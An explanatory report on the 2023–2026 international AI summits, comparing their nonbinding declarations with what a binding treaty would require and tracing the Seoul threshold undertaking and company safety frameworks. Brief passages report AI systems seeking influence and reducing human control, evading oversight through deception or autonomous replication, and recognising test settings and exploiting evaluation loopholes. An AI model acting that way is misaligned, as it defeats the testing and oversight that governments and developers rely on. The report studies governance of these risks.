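# AI summit declarations and binding international agreements on AI, 2023 to 2026

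## What makes an international agreement binding

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended in a nonbinding declaration, which states shared aims without creating legal duties for the governments that endorse it. No summit produced a treaty, a written agreement that creates duties under international law for the states that consent to it. Critics argue that governments could have started negotiating binding rules on the most capable AI systems soon after Bletchley, but instead spent the time on increasingly weak declarations. Others answer that governments would not have agreed to anything stronger, or that declarations often help make later treaties possible.

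The complaint bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the later summits weakened the safety content of the declarations (the dilution claim). Readers can check this by comparing the texts. Shortly before the Paris summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the statement, which experts called a "wasted opportunity" because it barely mentioned AI risks. After New Delhi, Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quoted Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Brakel said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

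The displacement claim is that the summits took attention and diplomatic effort away from treaty negotiations. This is much harder to test, because it concerns negotiations that did not happen. Good evidence would be a treaty proposal that governments shelved in favour of a summit, or statements from officials that they made that choice. Soft commitments could instead lead to treaty talks. Nolan quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who hoped that the voluntary company commitments made in New Delhi would begin "a process leading to binding international agreements".

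The attainability claim is that enough of the states that matter would have accepted binding terms. The United States and China matter most because, by Nolan's figure, they together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

An opportunity for a treaty was lost only if the declarations displaced work on a treaty and a treaty was attainable. Evidence that the declarations became much weaker on safety does not establish this, because a treaty may have been unattainable during that period.

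| Date | Host | Summit | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
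| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

The number of endorsers varied, but a long list is weak evidence of commitment when joining requires so little of a government. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union (EU), and New Zealand joined almost a year later. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text in Seoul, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' text. Business Standard counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union behind the Paris statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries for New Delhi, along with the EU and a UN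 agricultural fund.

### From proposal to entry into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty, sets out the general rules for making treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". This definition applies whatever the document is called, so a document titled "declaration" could be a treaty if the states that agreed to it meant it to be one.

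Whether an international agreement is binding depends on what the parties intended. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that where the parties have not stated their intent, lawyers infer it from the wording, the form and the negotiating history. Significant agreements between states count as binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so governments that do not want to be bound often say so explicitly. The New Delhi declaration uses the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" three times to describe the frameworks and principles that the summit promoted. The Bletchley declaration has no such disclaimer, but its main verbs are "affirm" and "resolve", and it makes no provision for ratification or entry into force.

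A treaty starts as a proposal from a government, a group of governments or an international organization. Governments must then agree on a negotiating mandate, which is a decision to open talks, usually made inside a standing body such as the UN General Assembly. The mandate sets the subject of the talks and who takes part, and often a deadline. These two steps are more political than legal, and a state that opposes the whole idea has its easiest chance to stop it here, before a text is drafted.

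Delegates draft the text, and the negotiating states adopt it. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adoption requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting is enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption ends the negotiation but does not yet bind any state.

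States then sign the treaty. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign for a country without special authorization, so the leaders who attended the AI summits could have signed a treaty there if one had already been mandated, negotiated and drafted. Signing expresses a state's formal support for the text. It can bind the state at once if the treaty says so, but large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, the act by which a state agrees to be bound. In many countries, the government needs the legislature's approval before it can ratify. The American rules, discussed later, are demanding.

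The last step is entry into force, the date from which the treaty binds its parties. Under Article 24, the treaty normally sets the condition for this. If it sets none, every negotiating state has to consent first. That would give each state a veto, so drafters usually specify a minimum number of ratifications. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 but came into force only in January 1980, once 35 states had ratified it. This took more than ten years even though, as the International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes, the text largely wrote down customary law that already bound states. Treaties can enter into force much faster, but adopting a text in, say, 2025 would not have meant binding rules that year.

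Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The state does not yet have to do what the treaty requires.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for several years about violations of a treaty that had never entered into force. They signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty (SALT II) in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. According to *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991), the State Department announced in 1981 that the country "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets reciprocated. President Reagan kept attacking the treaty in public and confirmed the policy only in May 1982. By 1985 he was accusing the Soviets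 of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited.

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from citing domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, so an AI treaty ratified by a hundred other countries would not bind the United States or China if they stayed out. This is why the attainability claim depends so heavily on those two countries.

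A party can sometimes leave or suspend a binding agreement. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, and most arms control agreements let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party's serious violation radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. This rule suits agreements that one party's cheating can undermine for everyone, and a limit on AI development would probably be such an agreement.

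### Why a state may prefer a nonbinding text

Lipson gives four reasons why governments choose informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible national pledge, to get around the political obstacles of ratification, to reach agreement quickly and quietly, and to be able to change or even renounce the agreement later without much trouble. Governments also use informal agreements for serious matters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to end the Cuban missile crisis.

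*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reviews the literature on the choice between binding and nonbinding agreements. It adds that states may promise more when they do not have to worry about enforcement, so a nonbinding text can be more ambitious than the treaty the same governments would have signed. When the commitment is legal, they tend to bargain hard and at length over every clause. A treaty is also harder to revise, which is a drawback in a field where the facts change within months.

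A state that chooses a declaration over a treaty mainly gives up credibility. In a treaty, a state stakes its reputation on keeping its promise, and if ratification brings a domestic law with it, people inside the country gain a means of holding their government to that promise. The other parties give up the legal claims and remedies they would have if the state ignored a treaty, and are left with complaints and political pressure. Abbott and colleagues concede that it is an open question how much this changes what states do, at least where no court or similar body has authority over the dispute. But they point out that governments take great care over the legal form of their agreements, which suggests that governments think it matters.

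For AI, these considerations support both binding and nonbinding agreements. Shaffer and Pollack report that states tend to choose binding law where the benefits of cooperation are large and the scope for opportunism and its costs are high. Frontier AI (the Bletchley text's term for the most capable general-purpose models) meets these conditions if it could cause a catastrophe and countries are racing to build it. But states tend to choose soft instruments where the facts are uncertain and the subject is politically charged, which is also true of AI. The choice of nonbinding texts in 2023 is therefore not by itself a sign of a mistake or bad faith. Governments that wanted to be seen acting but had no intention of accepting limits would also be expected to choose nonbinding texts, so the legal form alone does not reveal their motives.

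### Obligation, precision and delegation

The distinction between binding and nonbinding agreements is too coarse for some of the questions ahead. Abbott and colleagues propose three scales, and an agreement can rank high or low on each.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds. It ranges from unconditional treaty duties down to texts that expressly deny any intent to create legal duties. Treaty clauses that let parties avoid a firm duty, such as by requiring them only to "endeavor" to do something, fall in between.

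Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires. A ban on driving faster than 50 miles per hour is more precise than a ban on driving recklessly. The vaguer rule can still work in domestic law because courts work out over time what "recklessly" means. Between states, there is often no court with the authority to do this, so the government whose conduct is in question interprets the rule for itself.

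Delegation is the extent to which the parties give a third party authority to interpret the rules, oversee how states carry them out or settle disputes. The World Trade Organization, with its panels and appellate tribunal, has a high degree of delegation.

An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

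The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a text can be fully binding and still vague. Article VI commits the parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. This is a legal duty on every party, including the United States, Russia and China. But the article sets no date, no number of warheads and no test of good faith, so a government can claim to have complied after years of fruitless talks. The lawyer Richard Baxter, quoted by Lipson, called complaints of bad faith in negotiations required by treaty "mere rhetoric". Under Shaffer and Pollack's definition, a clause like Article VI counts as soft law even though it is part of a treaty in force. The treaty has much firmer clauses too, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them and to accept international inspection of their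 nuclear material.

An agreement's legal force is therefore separate from its content, and a nonbinding declaration could have the same wording as a treaty. None of the four summits' declarations is legally binding, so the claim that they were diluted on safety can be tested by comparing what they cover and how precisely they are worded.

Whether a binding agreement on AI was attainable depends on the kind of agreement, because the term covers very different bargains. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. States can often accept one easily, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, produced one on AI during this period. A treaty with fixed risk thresholds (stated levels of capability or danger at which a developer or government must act) would be far more precise. It would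 also involve more delegation if an outside body handled verification, which means checking that the parties comply. In 2024, a government might readily have signed a framework convention but refused outright to sign a treaty with fixed thresholds and outside verification.

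## How the Bletchley Declaration was made and what it says

On 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published five objectives for it. Governments and companies were to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree on a process for further collaboration, discuss what individual organisations should do to make their systems safer, look for areas of joint research, and show how safe AI could do good. None of the objectives was to negotiate a treaty or other new rules for states. The closest was the one on collaboration, which covered "how best to support national and international frameworks".

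Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened formal talks with other countries that week. Clifford, who had co-founded a startup incubator, worked on the summit for only ten weeks before it took place, and later described the preparations in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. Ten weeks is very little time to agree on a negotiating mandate, let alone a treaty text.

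### What the hosts ruled out

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) left risks outside the summit's focus on frontier AI to existing international and domestic processes. It also welcomed other countries' work on "voluntary measures" as a quick, interim step while people learned more about the technology. The word "interim" leaves room for binding rules later, so the British position was to wait rather than reject such rules on principle.

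On 26 October, six days before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that Britain's answer to the risks was "not to rush to regulate". He cited a general presumption in favour of innovation and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He preferred to build expertise inside government. His government had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he announced a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. He also declined to support a moratorium on advanced AI development, according to The Guardian's *Sunak announces UK AI safety institute but declines to support moratorium* (2023).

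Sunak was speaking about British law, but his argument counts even more against an early treaty, which is usually harder to amend than a statute. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the premise that we do not understand AI. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he called that idea "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. That is a good answer for known harms such as biased decisions, but a weaker one for models that did not exist yet, whose abilities even their developers could not reliably predict.

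Sunak also said that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", but without a law, his testers could examine an unreleased model only if its developer let them.

### Inviting China

The government decided early to invite China. Clifford told ChinaTalk that an international discussion of AI governance would not have been credible without at least an invitation, although some people in Sunak's party disliked the idea. He and some colleagues went to Beijing for talks and found the Chinese side much more willing than expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI used much the same risk categories as Western safety researchers, such as autonomous replication and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

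South China Morning Post's *UK PM Rishi Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* reported on 26 October that Sunak could not guarantee that anyone from China would attend, but Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day.

Clifford said the organisers had two layers of agreement in mind. They expected the global layer to be "thin" and said so publicly from the start. The layer among Western countries was "quite thick and getting thicker". He also thought the timing had been lucky, because in late 2023 China "felt very behind" in AI and export controls on advanced chips seemed to be working. By the time of the interview, confidence in Chinese AI had recovered. He doubted that a summit in May 2024 would have produced even the declaration, though he said this might be too pessimistic.

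Clifford helped to organise the summit, so he had a reason to present the result as the most that anyone could get. If he was right about the timing, his account partly supports both sides of the argument over whether an opportunity was lost. China may have been more open to an agreement in late 2023 than it was a few months later, and the hosts used that moment for a thin text. But if they could barely get a thin text agreed at the best moment, they probably could not have got a binding one.

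### No recorded proposal for binding terms

No government is on record as proposing binding terms for Bletchley. The British government's published aims contain no such proposal. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), which drew on a draft of the declaration and other documents that participants had received, does not report one either.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was the most likely candidate. According to Milligan and Deutsch, it wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and it wanted any summit agreement to be compatible with the EU's own AI legislation. That legislation was still unfinished, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted reports that new disagreements over foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) could prevent its adoption, with perhaps one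 round of talks left.

The public record contains no treaty proposal that governments shelved for Bletchley, which counts against the claim that the summit displaced treaty talks, although some government may have raised the idea of a treaty in private. A critic could reply that the British hosts chose the objectives and ran the drafting, so other governments had little occasion to ask for a treaty. That is a fair criticism of Britain's limited ambition, but it isn't evidence that the summit replaced treaty talks.

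### What changed in the last two weeks of drafting

The draft that Milligan and Deutsch reported on was dated 16 October. Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, and the governments agreed to the declaration on the first day of the summit, so the delegates probably arrived to endorse a finished text. The final version, which the UK government published, is softer than the draft in several places.

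| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| How people develop and use AI | AI "must be" human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" all of these |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
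| Weight of misuse and control risks | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" that "may arise" |
| Systems whose developers bear special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

It is not publicly known who asked for these changes. They made no legal difference, but the change to the passage on control matters. In the draft, governments described one way people could lose control of AI, which was that systems might try to gain influence for themselves. The final phrase could equally cover that or an ordinary malfunction. Not every edit weakened the text. The draft's "significant, even catastrophic, harm" became "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is if anything stronger.

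So the Bletchley text had already been diluted somewhat before the first summit opened. Any comparison of later declarations with it uses a compromise as the baseline.

### What the governments recognised, resolved and asked

The declaration opens with the benefits of AI. The governments "affirm" that AI should be safe and "recognise" that this is a "unique moment to act". They then devote a full paragraph to concerns that reach well beyond frontier AI, including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and "affirm the necessity and urgency of addressing them". The British hosts had wanted to leave these concerns largely to other bodies.

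The passage on frontier AI is the most important for safety. It defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also covers some specialised systems that could cause harm. The governments trace the risks to deliberate misuse and problems of control, and are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accept that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They draw the modest conclusion that "deepening our understanding" of the risks, and of actions to address them, is "especially urgent". They do not call on anyone to license, delay or stop the development of a model.

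The verb "resolve" appears four times. The governments resolve:

- to work together to ensure safe AI and promote cooperation on the broad range of risks;
- to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks and bring in more countries;
- to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety;
- to sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research.

Each of these four commitments contains the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". The governments therefore created no negotiating body and gave no mandate for treaty talks, but did not rule them out. In September the British government had named the United Nations and the Council of Europe among the bodies whose work the summit would build on, and both can host treaty negotiations.

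The governments come closest to promising regulation when they commit to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times in the declaration. The governments also accept, in two places, that their approaches may vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. Their agenda for frontier risk is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which means that each country makes its own.

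The governments ask little of developers. They "affirm" that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. They "encourage" all relevant actors to be open, but only to a "context-appropriate" degree, about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The declaration sets no minimum standard for the tests and does not require independent testers.

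On the three scales that Abbott and colleagues proposed, the declaration scores as follows:

- **Obligation: very low.** The governments affirm, recognise, welcome, note, encourage and resolve, but they never undertake a legal duty. Only the lack of an express disclaimer keeps the text off the very bottom of the scale.
- **Precision: low.** The definition of frontier AI is relative to the best models of the day and contains no measurable threshold. The only date for any future action is 2024, when the governments "look forward to meeting again". It is hard to think of a policy on AI that would clearly violate the text.
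- **Delegation: none.** The research network was to supply evidence for policy, without any authority over the governments that received it.

### The testing arrangement

On the second day, a smaller group agreed on something more specific. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The list of companies has ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (There are nine companies if Google DeepMind counts as part of Google.)

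The participants acknowledged the need to rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after release. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries, with a focus on national security, public safety and serious harm to society. They would "plan to" share the results with other countries where the developer intended to deploy the model, if they could do so safely. They would also work towards shared testing methods and, in time, shared standards. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their own models.

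Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* reported that leading companies had agreed to let the British government test their latest models, under a deal that was not legally binding. The published statement is weaker, because in it the companies and governments only "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. It contains no promise by a company to hand over a model by a certain date or to delay a release if the tests go badly, and it sets no risk threshold at which governments would step in.

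It was still clearly more precise than the declaration, since it named the participants, the kinds of harm to test for and the stages at which testing should happen. It scored no higher on obligation, because "will plan to" commits a government only to an intention. It also delegated nothing to an international body. The governments got more specific once the group was smaller and China was absent, which fits Clifford's description of a thin global layer and a thicker Western one. Perhaps these countries could have turned the arrangement into a treaty among themselves, but it would have placed no limits on Chinese developers.

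### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley's other main product was a scientific report. In his speech before the summit, Sunak proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The documents that Milligan and Deutsch described set out plans for an annual summary of existing research, with experts nominated by the participating countries. At the summit, the governments agreed that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair the writing group. According to the UK government, a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise the group.

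The first full edition came out in January 2025. The second and latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed safety institute) provided much of the secretariat. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, which had backed the first edition.

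The second edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 report, which also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a new UN scientific panel. Bengio co-chairs that panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and it released a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The second edition is therefore closer to the original British focus on frontier AI, although the summits' declarations came to give safety less space.

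Two of the report's findings bear directly on the choices governments made in 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Sunak had stressed the first danger when he argued against hurried laws, but the report gives both equal weight. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. This weakens the testing arrangement, which relied on such evaluations to reveal dangerous capabilities in time.

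The report does not commit any government to anything. Its writers had full discretion over the content. It makes no specific policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. That independence probably makes it easier for rival states to keep nominating experts, but it also allows a government to support the report and ignore its findings. A treaty on frontier AI would need some agreed account of the risks, which the report partly provides. Governments would still have to decide which risks justify limits and who should check compliance.

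### Reactions in November 2023

Many who praised the declaration cared most about who had signed it. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), co-written by someone who had just joined a UN advisory body on AI, said the text "struck all the right chords" and called it a "remarkable feat" to have brought China, the EU and the United States together. Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* reported similar views from analysts, including one who hoped that AI and climate change could steady relations between Beijing and Washington.

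Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that two weeks earlier, the summit's whole package, including the testing arrangement, the scientific report and the plan for more summits, would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He also called the summit's aims narrow. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, calls the summit "a very good idea" and very well executed overall, despite Sunak's "silly decision" to interview the entrepreneur Elon Musk in public.

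ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized the declaration's content for "a clear lack of steps for regulating the technology" and saw a deep international split despite the joint signature. Fortune (2023) considered the declaration mostly a good snapshot of how its signatories understood AI's promises and risks, and found this unsurprising after all the lobbying before the summit.

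The critics were right that the declaration required almost nothing, but its defenders could still value it as a first step. One reader of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gave the wording "maybe B+" and hoped that "international agreements with teeth" would follow. The same reader noticed that the governments had not mentioned an AI takeover. The October draft had come closer, with a line about systems that seek influence.

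Gill expected that the voluntary arrangements "could quickly morph into regulatory requirements" in the United States and Europe. More than two years later, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

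## What the Seoul summit added and what became of it

The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, a little over six months after Bletchley. Governments signed three texts there, and companies signed a fourth.

| Text | Who signed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Shared aims for AI governance |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same leaders, as an annex to the declaration | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
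| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative | Severe risks and thresholds, innovation, inclusivity |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Safety frameworks for each company's own models |

The leaders' group consisted of the EU and the same ten countries that had joined the testing arrangement at Bletchley, so the "thick" layer of cooperation that Matt Clifford had described now had its own documents.

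China signed none of the three government texts. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* notes that Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions in person, but does not list China as a signatory. The announcement gives no reason, so it is unclear whether China refused or the hosts never asked. The leaders' declaration calls for protecting "democratic values", which Beijing might well have objected to, but the ministers' statement does not use that phrase. Clifford had doubted that a summit in May 2024 could have produced even the Bletchley Declaration, and Seoul suggests he was right as far as China's signature is concerned.

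### Safety, innovation and inclusivity

The criticism that the Seoul summit diluted the focus on safety starts with its agenda. Before the summit, the UK government announced in *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* that the talks would cover making AI more inclusive and advancing innovation, as well as safety. In his opening remarks, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as guiding values, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). The leaders adopted all three as "interrelated goals".

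The leaders' declaration says little about what could go wrong. The leaders mention a "broad range of risks" and the particular responsibility of frontier developers, then move on to development goals, digital divides and sustainable infrastructure. The word "catastrophic", which governments had accepted at Bletchley, does not appear in any of the three government texts, where the strongest word is "severe".

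The ministers were much more specific the next day.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Particular concern about biotechnology | Models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models that could "evade human oversight", including through deception or autonomous replication |
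| Role of governments | "respective risk-based policies" | A role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" in their own jurisdictions |
| Risk thresholds | None | A plan to identify them, with proposals before the next summit |

The most important addition at Seoul was the line on control. The October 2023 draft of the Bletchley text had included a sentence about AI systems that might seek influence, but officials cut it. In Seoul, ministers from countries as different as India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United States recognised a similar possibility, and they referred to a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its capability to do so.

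Safety remains prominent in the ministerial statement, with six paragraphs to innovation's four and inclusivity's three, and much of the final part returns to risk. The claim that the new aims diluted safety therefore has some merit for the leaders' declaration but very little for the ministerial statement, which is more precise on frontier risk than anything agreed at Bletchley. The new agenda's lasting effect was probably on the summit format, because once safety was one of three aims, a later host could change the balance among them without appearing to abandon the series.

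### The undertaking on risk thresholds

The ministers said they would work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also said they would define which capabilities could pose such risks. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the French summit in February 2025.

The ministers signed a plan to identify thresholds and stated an ambition to have proposals ready, so a government could contribute no proposal without breaking the agreement. The coverage suggested a stronger commitment. The UK government reported that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", and its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said they would "collaborate to set thresholds". Computer Weekly went further with the headline *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

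Even so, the undertaking had a subject, an expected product and a date, while the Bletchley Declaration's passage on frontier risk had no comparable task with a deadline. The undertaking also concerned a question that negotiators of a strict AI treaty would need to settle first, since they cannot write a duty to act at a threshold until they agree where the threshold lies. But it fell well short of a negotiating mandate, because the ministers named no body to do the work and did not say that the results would become rules.

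In the Paris statement, governments noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but set no shared thresholds, and no joint proposal from the Seoul signatories is on the public record. France, the host, had itself signed the ministerial statement that called for thresholds by the Paris summit.

This is stronger evidence for the dilution claim than any change of tone, because governments let a specific task on frontier risk lapse within nine months. It is less helpful to the displacement claim, because governments both started and dropped the threshold work within the summit series, rather than neglecting an existing treaty process in favour of the summits. A critic can fairly say that governments abandoned a useful first step towards binding limits, but would still have to show that they might have gone further.

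### What the companies promised

With no shared thresholds from governments, the job of setting them fell to the companies. Their commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, are voluntary. The main ones work in sequence:

1. The company assesses the risks of each frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
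2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it can reduce them. It explains how it chose the thresholds, gives examples and monitors how close its models are to them. An observer should be able to assess whether a model has crossed one.
3. It sets out in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, including the safeguards it will use and how it will secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.
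4. It goes on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. "In the extreme", it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It publishes all this as a safety framework before the Paris summit, and explains any later change of approach in public.

The fourth step is the most demanding promise in any of the Bletchley or Seoul texts because it sets out when a company has to stop. But the company itself sets the thresholds, measures the model against them and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Home governments may give input on the thresholds "as appropriate". A company may also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

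Under one clause, companies' thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If governments had agreed on thresholds for frontier AI, the companies that signed would already have promised to follow them.

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from the previous month that three of four leading developers had not yet given the British institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at Bletchley. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak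 for themselves".

### How many companies published a framework

When the nonprofit evaluator METR first compared policies of this kind in 2024, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had detailed ones.

The deadline was the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an AI industry watchdog, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. The ten included Elon Musk's company xAI, even though it had published a draft dated 10 February. Six of the 16 signatories got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

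Three days before the summit, the UK government added four companies to the official list of signatories, as MLex (2025) noticed. The additions were 01.AI and MiniMax, which are Chinese, and Magic and Nvidia, which are American, bringing the total to 20. Counting xAI's draft, between seven and 12 of the 20 had published a framework in some form by the summit.

At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The rush around the deadline suggests that the Seoul commitments led companies to act sooner than they otherwise would have. The number had not grown by September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted 12 developers with a framework, or 60% of the signatories.

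METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight companies. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI had published no framework for severe risks. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not accept either as a framework for severe risks.

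All three Chinese signatories are on that list. Chinese companies did sign domestic commitments with similar wording, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw as a possible basis for convergence. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul text.

### What the frameworks lack

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

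The criteria are deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues admit that low scores may be natural in such a new field. The reviewers belong to SaferAI, a nonprofit that also helped third-placed G42 write its framework. It may be fairer to judge the companies against what they have shown to be possible. A developer that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median.

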